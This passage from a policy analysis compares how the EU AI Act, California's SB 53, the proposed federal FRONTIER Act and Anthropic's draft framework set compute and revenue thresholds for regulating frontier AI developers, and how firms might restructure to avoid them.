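The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with a judgement about capabilities. It treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will.

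A provider can try to rebut the presumption, which the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the model best and lets the Commission set a low threshold without permanently covering every harmless model above it. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model keeps its status and the provider must meet the full safety duties.

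The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. An annex lists the factors to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market there. Six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

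The European rules are much harder to avoid by restructuring than a revenue test, because the presumption and the designation power both apply to the model, regardless of the provider's size. A small laboratory that used 10^24 operations to distill a powerful model would be outside the California act but could still face designation in Europe.

The EU test has gaps of its own. The duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, so a laboratory that only uses its model internally may have no duties. Comparing models with the current leaders is a questionable way to measure danger, because a model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if 20 better models exist by then. Providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP don't have to notify the Commission, so it may learn about a dangerous small model only after its release.

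Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can raise or lower the figure, or add other benchmarks, as algorithms and chips improve. The Center for Data Innovation prefers this to a fixed number and wants Congress to go further by having a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The think tank also finds no strong technical basis for the existing figures. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration first chose it in 2023.

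### How California can update its definitions

The legislature made SB 53 slower to adapt when it dropped the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" and instead had the Department of Technology give yearly advice. The attorney general could have responded to a new avoidance scheme by issuing a rule. Now the department can only describe the scheme, and changing the definition requires a bill.

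There were reasons to remove the power, but the legislature could have addressed them without doing so. The attorney general also enforces the act and may be tempted to stretch its coverage, so the legislature could have given the power to another agency. Developers want to know their obligations before they commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run, so the legislature could have delayed each change by a year.

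California's ordinary legislative calendar makes the process slow. If the department recommends a change at the start of 2027 and the legislature passes it that autumn, the change will normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at Ball's rate of improvement, developers would need about a fifth as much computing power for the same result as when the department wrote its advice. The legislature could also raise the revenue threshold when it takes up the change, as it did in 2025.

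Under SB 53, the department should favour tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, prefer simple definitions, and follow a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. The act does not include resistance to avoidance, one of LawAI's four qualities, among the factors to weigh. The department could still consider it under the act's general purposes, and would have good reason to, because the simplest definition is often the easiest to avoid.

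LawAI also recommended ways to keep definitions current: a clause stating the law's purpose, periodic reviews, and a body with the information and expertise to make updates. California has periodic reviews, but the department that conducts them can't update the definitions. Small developers don't have to tell the state their revenue, research spending or affiliates' names, so the department would have to use public information to estimate how many companies a different threshold would cover.

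Anthropic raised a similar concern when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but said that it might miss some powerful models and that regulators should be able to update the rules.

Coverage affects what the state can learn as well as whom it can punish. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that treats coverage as one of California's formative choices, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later lawmaking. Under the present test, almost all of that evidence comes from companies with high sales. If a small laboratory finds a dangerous ability in its model and no incident follows, it doesn't have to tell the state, and the next review of the definitions will lack that information.

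### The federal bills

Congress may replace the state tests before any of them changes. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and placed binding duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft also used the states' compute threshold of 10^26. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a revenue threshold for "frontier developers" among the draft's departures from the state laws, which suggests that even its lower tier had a minimum size.

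The same sponsors had dropped the $500 million test by 23 July, when they introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as part of the same broader plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as the first step but divides developers by revenue and spending together, counted with affiliates over the previous 36 months:

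- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
- A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

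Anthropic's June framework combines its tests differently. It would cover a developer whose models take more than 10^25 operations and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table applies the tests to five invented developers without affiliates, assuming their yearly sales and spending stay constant for three years.

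| Developer | State acts | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales; $1.5 billion in AI spending; model at 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| $50 million in AI sales; $100 million in AI spending; model at 1.2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Retailer with $40 billion in sales, none from AI; $150 million in AI spending; model at 1.2 × 10^26 | Large | Basic duties | Not covered |
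| $600 million in AI sales; $700 million in AI spending; model at 5 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Covered |
| $2 billion in AI sales; $4 billion in AI spending; model at 5 × 10^26 | Large | Very large | Covered |

The laboratory without sales spends $4.5 billion in three years, more than four times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer, but it escapes the bill's upper tiers because they require both revenue and spending. The revenue threshold is low, though. A developer meets it with average sales of about $17 million a year, so it would be pointless for a company with any successful product to hold back sales to stay under it. Requiring either revenue or spending would cover the laboratory, but with a revenue threshold of $50 million it would also make the start-up in the second row a large developer.

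The FRONTIER Act would cover fast-growing companies much sooner than the state acts, because it applies its thresholds on the first day of every month. The company in the earlier example starts selling in July 2027 and brings in $80 million a month. It would become large on 1 January 2029 under the state acts, but on 1 August 2027 under the FRONTIER Act if it had already spent $1 billion on development. The three-year period also makes it hard for a company to leave the category by cutting sales or spending for a year.

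The bill counts as spending the money that a developer pays or owes for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, no matter how its accounts or tax returns treat it. That should prevent some relabelling, but a developer might still argue that it paid nothing for computing power that an outside investor supplied for free.

The bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", while the state acts cover control "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the bill makes a company an affiliate of a laboratory it owns through a holding company, but not of one it owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading because it would exempt the most obvious case. Congress should still fix the wording, because it would give a parent company's lawyers an argument they wouldn't have under any of the state acts. The bill also doesn't define "control".

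Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, taking into account that algorithms and chips are becoming more efficient. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower a compute threshold, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If dangerous models became possible at 2 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

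In other respects the bill gives companies less reason to restructure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish risk assessments with a new model. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power applies regardless of size, so a company could not escape it by separating its laboratory unless the laboratory also stayed below 10^26 operations.

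The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. If it passed, the $500 million threshold would lose most of its importance, and companies would plan around the federal tiers.

### Anthropic's draft and the fight over 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the draft as the June framework translated into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

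David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and Sacks argued on 30 November that rich laboratories could absorb the rules' costs more easily than smaller rivals.

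Sacks's objection would be much stronger if compute were the only trigger. A run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, so one of 10^25 should cost roughly $10 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the June framework would exempt a start-up with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. If a final bill keeps that condition, the bill will apply to very few of the small companies Sacks wants to protect.

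The hundredfold gap is also less reassuring than it sounds. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls to a fifth each year, then in a little under three years it will take only 10^25 operations to match today's leading models. A threshold that looks far too low in 2026 could be about right in 2029 if the concern is what today's best models can do.

The framework's revenue test counts only "AI-derived" revenue, which sensibly leaves out a retailer's grocery sales but is harder to measure than gross revenue. A software company that adds an AI assistant to an office package and raises the price by a tenth could attribute the tenth, the whole price or something in between to AI. The spending test would probably cover the largest such companies anyway. The framework's list of criteria doesn't mention affiliates, so a bill based on it would need an aggregation rule to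 stop a group from dividing its AI revenue and research among subsidiaries.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill for its enforcement provisions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, and only after persuading a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

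Weak enforcement makes restructuring less attractive, because a company has little reason to break itself up to escape a power the government can seldom use. The trigger therefore deserves more care if Congress chooses a stronger bill, though this is hardly an argument for weak enforcement.

### Naming the companies

The White House has taken a simpler approach by asking particular companies to sign up. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

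The agreement lists companies by name instead of setting a threshold, so none of the six can drop out by reporting lower revenue or compute. It also brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois does. But it covers only companies that the government invited and that were willing to sign, which leaves out Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek, the two best examples of well-funded laboratories with low revenue.

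A company can also leave a voluntary accord without restructuring, though leaving openly would annoy the White House. Restructuring might be more discreet. If one of the six signatories spun off its frontier laboratory, the new company would not have signed the accord, and the government could only ask it to sign.
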